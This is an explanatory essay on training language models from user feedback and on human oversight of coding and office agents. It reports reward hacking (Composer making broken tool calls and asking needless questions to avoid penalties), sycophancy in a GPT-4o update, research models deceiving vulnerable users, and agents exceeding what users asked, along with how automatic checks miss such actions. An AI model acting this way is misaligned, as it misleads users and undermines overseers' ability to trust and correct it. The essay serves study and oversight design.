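A stored note about one analyst's preferences affects only that analyst's drafts, and the analyst can read it. Companies also train models on feedback from many users, which changes everyone's drafts because it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. An analyst can't search the weights for a mistaken preference and delete it, and may never learn that other people's ratings influenced their drafts.

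### From a reaction to a changed model

Training of this kind usually runs in a loop. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe a version at Meta, where people can put a heart on a chatbot's reply:

1. Meta records which replies get a heart. Only about 0.1% do.
2. The team builds a training set. It assembled a million replies, with enough hearted ones to make up 10% of the set. Some developers also filter their data at this point, but a trial of filtering brought Meta's team only marginal improvements, and it did no major filtering.
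3. It fits a reward model, which estimates how likely a reply is to get a heart.
4. It trains the chatbot. The chatbot writes four replies to each prompt, the reward models score them, and training makes replies like the best one more likely.
5. It tests the new version, first with the reward models and then in an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions.
6. A version that passes can go to all users, whose reactions feed the next round.

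A heart judges one reply on its own. When raters compare two replies, the reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula. Meta's team used it for a second reward model, which learned from expert annotators which replies were helpful. If a reward model gives replies A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

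Only the difference between the scores matters, and equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose 100 people compare a brief that measures employment (A) with one that measures earnings (B), and 70 choose A. The best-fitting scores differ by ln(70/30), or about 0.85, which the formula converts back to a probability of 0.7.

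Training for the highest score then pushes the model towards employment for everyone, unless something in the request suggests a preference for earnings. The 30 people who wanted earnings narrow the gap between the scores but don't change which brief scores higher. The formula also gives the same 0.85 whether all 100 people slightly favoured employment or two groups held firm and opposite views.

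Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. These pairs still come from the same judgments a reward model would be trained on.

### What each kind of feedback misses

Explicit feedback, such as a heart or a thumbs-down, is easy to interpret as approval or disapproval, but few people give it, and they give it unevenly. At Meta, hearts were concentrated in emotional conversations with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly. The reward model therefore learned mostly about positive tone. It also tended to give lower scores to replies that rightly refused a request, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal.

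A rating also doesn't show why the user gave it. If the analyst gives the job-training brief a thumbs-up, the company can't tell whether the rating was for the clear prose, the quick reply or the verdict.

Implicit feedback is far more plentiful than explicit feedback, but someone has to decide what each behaviour means. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source code assistant that records a rejection if the programmer doesn't accept a suggestion within ten seconds, even if the programmer only looked away to answer the phone. Acceptance is ambiguous too, since people accept code that contains bugs.

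Follow-up messages are more informative because people say in words what was wrong. Many of these complaints apply to only one person, though. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a model to sort complaints from real conversations, and 47.9% were classified as ones that should apply to anyone asking the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a system should store that preference for that person, not train the model to apply it to everyone.

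Both kinds of feedback also miss decisions that the person didn't notice, such as the choice of employment in the brief.

### Learning from accepted code

The code editor Cursor trains its Tab model on implicit feedback from programmers. The model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. When it shows a suggestion, the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how the company uses whether programmers accept suggestions for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely.

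In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 0.25. This is Horvitz's threshold for acting, with a benefit of 0.75 and a harm of 0.25. But Cursor doesn't need a separate estimate of p, because the model learns from the rewards when not to make a suggestion. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

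This method needs data from the current version of the model, since reactions to an older version don't show how people would respond to the new one. Cursor therefore releases new versions throughout the day. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but programmers had fewer interruptions. This gave them more control over their attention, though these figures don't measure whether the accepted code was any better.

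In 2026 Cursor extended the approach to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the whole loop takes about five hours, including automated tests before each release. In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These changes are small, but an edit staying in the code is a better sign of its value than a user accepting it at first.

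Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its rewards, which researchers call reward hacking. At first, Cursor discarded examples with incorrect tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of replies containing edits fell sharply until the team noticed and changed the reward.

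Many of the agent's questions here served only to avoid a penalty, although an agent that asks more questions appears to give people more control. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in real use than in simulation, because "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". This is plausible for code that breaks, but not for errors that users don't notice.

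### Learning from what people write next

Researchers disagree about how useful follow-up messages are for training. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of people's feedback improved models on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that the feedback is better than such results imply, and that the models used as judges often fail to detect the improvement.

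Researchers planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult requests, then had models revise each answer both with and without a simulated user's comment. A large model fixed 95.6% of the errors with the comment and 86.3% without it, while a small model fixed 77.9% with it and 42.7% without. The researchers then asked a model judge to compare the two revisions in cases where only the one written with the comment had fixed the error. When the large model had written the revisions, the judge preferred the correct one only 54.6% of the time.

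In real conversations the judge did even worse, preferring the large model's corrected revision in only 34% of such cases. That figure is less reliable because the automated check of whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with human annotators on these conversations, though it agreed well with them on the planted errors. The study tested revised answers and did not retrain any models, but a company that uses model judges to filter its training data or test new versions may discard the corrections that people asked for.

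Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on follow-up messages without a judge or a reward model. Their method compares how probable each word of the original reply was before and after the model sees the person's next message:

Aᵢ = log [ P(wordᵢ | conversation, next message) / P(wordᵢ | conversation) ]

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier words in the reply. Training makes a word more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. Suppose the model gave "water" a probability of 0.40 at first and 0.04 after seeing the complaint. Then A is log(0.04/0.40), or about −2.3, so training makes the model less likely to add an explanation next time.

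Training the small open model Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations chosen for signs of feedback raised its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 49.3 to 51.9. Training it on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations raised the score only to 50.7 and slightly lowered its score on hard mathematics and coding tasks. Filtering for feedback therefore helps, though the method still works to some extent without it.

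Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method doesn't by itself distinguish benign feedback from attempts to steer the model towards harmful behaviour. Ordinary requests can also cause problems. If many officials respond to a lukewarm evaluation by asking for something more positive, the model may learn to write flattering evaluations from the start, even for later users who haven't asked for them.

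### Rewarding a reply for what follows

Most training scores each reply by itself, which favours a complete answer over a useful question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. For each possible reply, a second model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward is the average result:

reward(reply) = E[ task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement ]

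Task success measures how close the final product comes to the user's goal. The middle term penalizes making the user read and write a lot, and λ sets how severe the penalty is. Another model scores how engaging the conversation was.

In one case, a simulated user asked for a program to split a text file into words. The ordinary model assumed the user wanted lower-case text with common words removed. CollabLLM asked about such choices first and then produced a correct program. A reward for immediate helpfulness scored the ordinary model's reply higher because it looked more complete, while a reward that accounted for later turns scored the questions much higher. In simulated document writing, training on this longer-term reward also produced better documents than training on immediate rewards.

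In the user study, 201 people each used one of three models to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least eight turns. The models were a small Llama model, the same model with instructions to ask questions, and CollabLLM, which Wu and colleagues had trained from the Llama model. Compared with the original Llama model, CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. People took longest with the model that was only instructed to ask questions, and one complained that it kept repeating the same ones. A user of the original model said it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while a user of CollabLLM said it made them think of things they never had before.

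This is good evidence that training can produce more useful questions than an instruction can. On a separate test, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, but it directly answered only 72% of clear questions, compared with 96% for GPT-4o.

CollabLLM's simulated users are a weakness. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained as assistants imitate users poorly, and that better assistants imitate them worse. When a model trained to behave like real users replaced an assistant model playing the user, GPT-4o's performance on coding and mathematics conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. CollabLLM's simulated users also started with a definite goal, such as reproducing a particular article, unlike the analyst, who hasn't noticed that the outcome measure needs choosing.

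### How the loop can reward loss of control

The main danger of training on approval is sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear, even when that makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

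OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI hasn't published a test that isolates each change, so the ratings may be only part of the cause.

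Automated tests of the updated model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't told them to look for sycophancy and had no release test for it. The company weighed their doubts against the good scores and user approval, and decided to release the model. The A/B test couldn't show whether those doubts were justified, because it measured much the same kind of approval as the new reward.

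By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. In its first statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

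In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on approval from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful replies. The models reliably learned to mislead or manipulate these users. For example, a booking assistant learned to report success when a booking had failed, because the user couldn't see the error. When only 2% of users were susceptible, a model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else, which is why a good average rating is weak evidence of safety. The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so the results show that training on approval can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does in practice.

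*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Relying on a model isn't disempowering in itself, just as following a doctor's advice isn't. Since a transcript rarely reveals what someone values, the study mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. The study filtered out purely technical conversations, then used a model to rate this potential in the rest, from none to severe.

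| Kind of distortion | How it can arise | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The model confirms a false belief | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment | The user leaves moral judgments to the model | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | The user leaves personal, value-laden actions to the model | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

*Share of all conversations. The last column also includes conversations with moderate potential.*

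Mild potential was much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Users usually asked for the judgment or the script themselves and rarely pushed back. Signs of actual harm included users saying they regretted sending a message the model had written. These counts are probably too low, because people who regret something later may not return to the same conversation to say so.

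The team then analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when there were signs that the user had acted against their own values or adopted someone else's judgment, but it was still above average when the user had apparently come to believe something false.

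These results don't prove that people prefer to give up control, because people who rate conversations may be unusual, each rating covers a whole conversation, and no one knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. The reversal is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify many of the harmful actions, and people who express regret will naturally give lower ratings. But the results are a strong reason not to use approval alone as a reward, since approval appears to be highest where a user's judgment is most at risk.

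Claude's developers don't train on approval alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. This is better than raw ratings would suggest, but it means ordinary training may not correct the problem.

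The job-training brief would probably score low in this study because the analyst asked for a technical task and never expressed regret. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often people lose control of decisions that they may not recognise as value judgments, such as the choice of outcome measure.

### Which remedies have evidence

The most direct evidence is for limiting how much users' approval counts in training. Han and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's chatbot that differed only in the weight given to users' heart reactions, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 increased hearts by 9.7% and a weight of 0.3 increased them by 28%, compared with a weight of 0. The 0.3 weight also reduced the helpfulness score more than the 0.1 weight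 did, and it produced repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Both weights reduced the safety score by a similar amount.

A small weight therefore limits some of the damage but doesn't remove it. The right weight also depends on the rest of the training, as OpenAI found when several changes together weakened its main signal. Han and colleagues didn't measure whether users kept their own judgment, so their experiment can't show what weight would avoid weakening it.

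Outcome measures track whether the output worked rather than whether the person liked it. Examples include Cursor's count of edits that stay in the code and CollabLLM's comparison with a finished document. Cursor's measure has produced improvements in live use, and CollabLLM's has produced them in simulation. But an edit can also stay in the code because nobody checked it, and Composer's sudden caution shows that models can exploit these measures too. For the brief, the outcome that matters might be whether councillors would make the same decision after seeing both employment and earnings. No product collects that automatically, so finding out would take a separate study.

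Testing for sycophancy before release addresses the gap that let the GPT-4o update through. The tests cost little compared with a failed release, and a company can run them on every version. There is less evidence that they catch more serious problems. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Further safety training improved the scores without removing much of the harmful behaviour, and using a model to judge and remove bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Tests should therefore include users of varying vulnerability, and long conversations as well as single questions. Anthropic adds that reducing sycophancy is "necessary but not sufficient", because users often invite the model to decide for them.

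Delayed ratings are the most obvious alternative to training on short-term approval, but the least tested. People who regretted their actions gave lower ratings, which suggests that later ratings could capture information that immediate ones miss. Delayed ratings would probably not help people who still believe something false, since those people kept approving. Long-term signals are also harder to learn from, as Han and colleagues found for continued use of a chatbot, which doesn't prove that users benefit. Sharma and colleagues recommend training on long-term outcomes but haven't tried it. A fair trial would ask a random sample of users to rate the same conversation immediately and again a month later, train one model on each set of ratings, and compare how often each model's users still agreed with their decisions after seeing the consequences.

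## Setting approvals and interruptions for agents

Feedback and training shape what a model tends to do, but an agent can cause harm in a single run, before anyone has rated its work. Suppose the analyst asks an agent to update the job-training brief with this year's records. The agent downloads the records, cleans them, runs the statistics, rewrites the text and emails the result to the councillors. The analyst can step in at four points:

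- Before the run, the analyst can read and change the agent's plan.
- Before a single action, such as deleting a file, the analyst can approve or refuse it.
- During the run, the analyst can interrupt the agent and redirect it.
- After the run, the analyst can review the result.

People can catch different mistakes at each of these points. If a plan includes the line "compare employment after six months", the analyst can change the outcome measure before anything depends on it. The analyst is unlikely to notice a poorly chosen measure when approving a single command, because the command that computes employment is harmless. Approving commands is more useful for stopping the agent from overwriting the original records. Reviewing the result can catch errors in the text, but it comes too late if the agent has already sent the email.

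### Agreeing on a plan

In co-planning, the person and the agent work out the plan together before the agent acts. The agent then carries out most of it.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft prototype agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. If a request is unclear, the agent first asks a question. It then writes a plan in ordinary language, which the user can edit directly or by message, and starts only when the user accepts the plan. During the run, the user can pause the agent, take over its browser and hand it back. Afterwards, the user can check the actions and screenshots behind each step.

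The researchers first tested Magentic-UI with another model playing the user, on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks with fixed answers. The system completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each task. It asked this user for help in only 10% of tasks, but relied on the user for the final answer in 18%. A little help from someone who knows how to do the task can therefore improve an agent's results considerably.

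Mozannar and colleagues then watched 12 people run three tasks at once, such as ordering a pizza and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. Participants often edited the plans to add their own preferences. Many also changed the plan mid-run, with mixed success, and one complained that the agent stuck to its original approach. Participants checked the agent's work unevenly. One noticed that the agent hadn't taken the aquarium prices from the official website but trusted the answer anyway.

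*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that lets researchers move back and forth between planning and execution. The plan sits inside the user's own document, and the user can assign each step to themselves or to the agent. The agent can run one step at a time or continue until it reaches a step assigned to the user. If the user corrects a step's output, for instance by removing irrelevant papers from a list, later steps use the corrected version.

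Sixteen researchers worked on open questions from their own projects, using both Cocoa and an ordinary chat window with the same underlying agent. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for chat. They spent 34% of the session just inspecting output with Cocoa, compared with 54% with chat. Ratings of ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that better steering produced more useful results. Cocoa had an editable plan and editable outputs, while the chat window had neither, so the study can't show which of the two made the difference.

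Participants using Cocoa edited about a third of the 86 steps in their plans and reassigned 17%. In the lab they gave most steps to the agent, partly from curiosity about what it could do and partly because they had little time. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week on their own research, they kept more steps for themselves, including strategic decisions, close reading and developing arguments. Short lab sessions may therefore overstate how much people want to delegate, although seven volunteers are weak evidence.

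### Approving single actions

Magentic-UI also checks individual actions. Its developers labelled each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so it requires the user's approval. Scrolling never is, so it doesn't require approval. Clicking a button might be, so the system uses another model to decide whether that click needs approval.

Participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Half thought approving an item for a shopping cart was unnecessary, and some disliked having to approve a change of plan they had just requested. Four wanted a third option besides approving and refusing, to tell the agent what to do instead.

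Coding agents have usually asked for approval far more often. Until recently, Claude Code by default showed a permission prompt before most commands and file edits, asking the user to approve that one action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

Most of the commands are probably safe, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. People may also reject a plan only because it needs one more detail. But the difference in how they respond to commands and plans makes sense if people engage more with proposals they can compare with their own goals. Plans are in ordinary language and come up once or twice in a task, while permission prompts mostly show code and can come up hundreds of times a day.

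Approval prompts often leave out what the person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

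Many users respond to frequent approval prompts by removing them. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain shell commands without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all prompts.

Even people who check an agent's code carefully may not check its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or using the internet. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, which was not significantly different from the 67% among the other developers.

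Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general, but they give little reason to expect that a warning about risk will make people read prompts more closely.

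A system should also be careful about what it infers from approvals and refusals. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that people may keep approving actions because they are tired, not because they have a stable preference, much as someone may leave a draft unedited because they only skimmed it. They also want systems to distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. If the analyst won't let the agent delete incomplete records, the agent shouldn't then filter them out.

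### An automatic check against human approval

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. In this mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version, in which Claude could freely read files and edit those inside the project, because users can inspect and reverse such edits through version control. Most other actions went to an automatic check, which saw the user's messages and the proposed action but not Claude's explanations, so that those explanations couldn't lead it to approve an action.

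If the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

Anthropic compared the check with people in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on code in an environment built for the study, and knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic ran the automatic check on the same commands. Its published totals imply the following breakdown:

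| | Tester stopped the command | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check stopped the command | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and the check stopped 89.0%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same.

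As the table shows, the check stopped 937 commands and the testers stopped 6 that it missed, so together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Asking a person to approve everything the check allows would therefore have raised the rate by 0.6 percentage points, and people would have had to answer nearly all the old prompts. The testers stopped 5% of the commands that the check missed and 15% of those it caught, so the commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

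Letting people overrule the check could have been much worse. If each blocked command had become an ordinary prompt, and testers had answered as they did in the study, they would have approved 800 of the 937 commands that the check stopped. The remaining 137 are fewer than the testers stopped by themselves. A person who sees only a few flagged actions, each with a reason, may well pay more attention than someone answering their fiftieth routine prompt. The experiment didn't test this, although it matters a great deal for how to combine the check with human approval.

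The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. People guarding their own data might check commands more closely. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also sells the product that did well in its study. The gap is probably too large for these problems to explain all of it, but the 13.6% figure may not apply to an experienced engineer working on a live system.

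A check must also let safe actions through, since one that blocked everything would have scored 100% on catching dangerous commands. In Anthropic's tests of the earlier version, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff, which is low enough to be practical. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check flagged the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Anthropic acknowledges that the automatic check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

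The programmer Simon Willison accepts that an automatic check is better than constant approvals, but points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He would rather find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

Research from outside the company also suggests that people approve too much. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some had a model review the actions, and some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The written rules stopped less overreach than either of the other methods, and a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Letting users write their own policies may not give them more control, because they have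 to foresee the problems that the policies should prevent.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. Among those that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. An action counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

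This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and a model graded the harm. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs overall, and they could differ simply because the safety systems flag the two kinds of session for different reasons. Users also chose their mode. *Choose a permission mode*, Anthropic's user guide, recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so manual sessions may include more of the work where serious harm is possible.

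In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The published evidence on auto mode covers only Claude Code, where programmers can usually test the result and restore an earlier version. An analyst who uses an agent for office work may worry more about an email to the wrong person or a confidential file in a shared folder. Auto mode also checks only for harmful actions, so even the best possible check wouldn't stop an agent from measuring employment instead of earnings, and the analyst could still lose control of what the brief concludes.

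### Interrupting an agent at work

Before auto mode became the default, experienced users were already manually approving less and interrupting more than new users. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. The paper also measured interruptions per turn, where a turn is one stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

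Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. The tester study, published six months later, supports that argument.

But the rise in interruptions is only modest evidence that experienced users keep control. People who complete 750 sessions within a few months are unusual, and may have worked this way from early on. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. And people can interrupt only when they notice a problem. The most common reason for interrupting was to give Claude missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

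Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that developers step in mainly to keep an agent on the task they intended. They said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% cited a risky command the agent was about to run. An interface that shows the agent's current goal and approach would therefore help with most interruptions more than one that shows a stream of commands.

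The agent can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to get approval for an action. A question such as "employment or earnings?" lets the analyst make a decision that a permission prompt would not have raised. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers wanted agents to check in when instructions were ambiguous. Magentic-UI's participants also wanted more such questions, and two preferred to get several at once.

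### Matching the oversight to the action

Asking about everything wears out the attention that people need for the few actions that matter. A simple calculation shows when a prompt is worth its cost. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, h the chance that the person stops it if it is, L the loss they would prevent, and t the time the prompt takes. The average gain from asking is

p × h × L − t

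Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful, that the harm would take ten hours (36,000 seconds) to repair, and that a prompt takes five seconds. With h at 0.17, the rate for testers early in a session, each prompt saves about 6.1 seconds of repair time on average, so prompting is barely worthwhile. With h at 0.05, the rate after 50 prompts, it saves only 1.8 seconds, which is less than the prompt takes. An automatic check with h at 0.89 would save about 32 seconds and interrupt people only for the occasional false alarm.

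A designer can raise L by keeping prompts for actions with high stakes that nobody can reverse, and can probably raise h by asking rarely. There should be few such actions. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, a model judged that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions through the company's public API were irreversible, which would mean about one prompt in 125 actions. Applied to the brief, this gives four kinds of oversight:

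| Oversight | When to use it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | The action changes nothing and exposes nothing | Reading the dataset, computing averages |
| Later review | The action changes something, but the analyst can easily undo it before it matters | Editing the draft, adding a chart |
| Automatic check | The action is usually safe but could do harm, and comes up too often for a person to judge each time | Running a script, installing software |
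| Live approval | The stakes are high and nobody can undo the action | Emailing councillors, uploading earnings records, deleting the only copy of a file |

The same action can belong in different rows. Deleting a file needs live approval if it is the only copy, but later review is enough if a backup exists. Making an action reversible is therefore often better than asking for approval. The agent could work on a copy of the records and save the email as a draft, so that only sending it would need approval.

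*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's customers already divide their work in roughly this way. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when Claude is changing live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These are a vendor's success stories, so they show that the division is workable but don't show that it prevents harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

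Reviewing an agent's actions later works only if the person does it and has a record to review. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited agents' actions. For the brief, the agent should list what it changed, and the analyst should check that list before approving the email.

A live approval prompt needs to state what the action will do, whether anyone can undo it, and how it relates to the request. A person can judge "Send the brief to 24 councillors. You can't recall this email. You asked me to update the brief, but not to send it" much more easily than a line of code. The analyst can block actions that should never happen, such as uploading earnings records to an outside service. In Claude Code, such a rule applies in every mode, so it works even when nobody is paying attention.

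Reversibility can be a poor guide when the person might not notice the problem. The agent can restore dropped records with one line of code, but the analyst won't know to ask if nothing in the finished brief shows that records are missing. Choices that could change the conclusion therefore belong in the plan, even if they are easy to undo.

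## Checking whether the model's suggestions settle the person's decisions

Putting a choice in the plan lets the person make it, but the agent usually recommends an option too. Suppose the agent asks whether the job-training brief should measure employment or earnings and argues well for employment, and the analyst agrees. The log would show a human decision, but not whether the analyst would have agreed just as readily to earnings. To find that out, someone has to change the agent's recommendation and keep everything else the same.

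In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin checked whether a model's suggestions settled the decisions of 50 professional analysts. In *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), Anthropic describes the trial as a test of the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

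### A coin flip behind the agent's advice

The analysts spent about an hour using Claude Code to evaluate an advisory service for members of a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board had to decide whether to roll the service out to all farms or discontinue it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%, but hadn't defined productivity. All the analysts had passed a test on causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what effect something had. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese press account, adds that 65% of them had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience.

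Before making a recommendation, each analyst had to settle four questions about the analysis, each with two defensible answers. The options below come from *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), and the percentages come from 新智元.

| Decision | One option | The other option | Analysts who went with the agent's lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
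| How to weight the farms | Count every farm equally | Give bigger producers more weight | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time between farms that joined and farms that didn't | Compare the farms directly and adjust for their differences | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Only those that enrolled | The whole membership | 81% |

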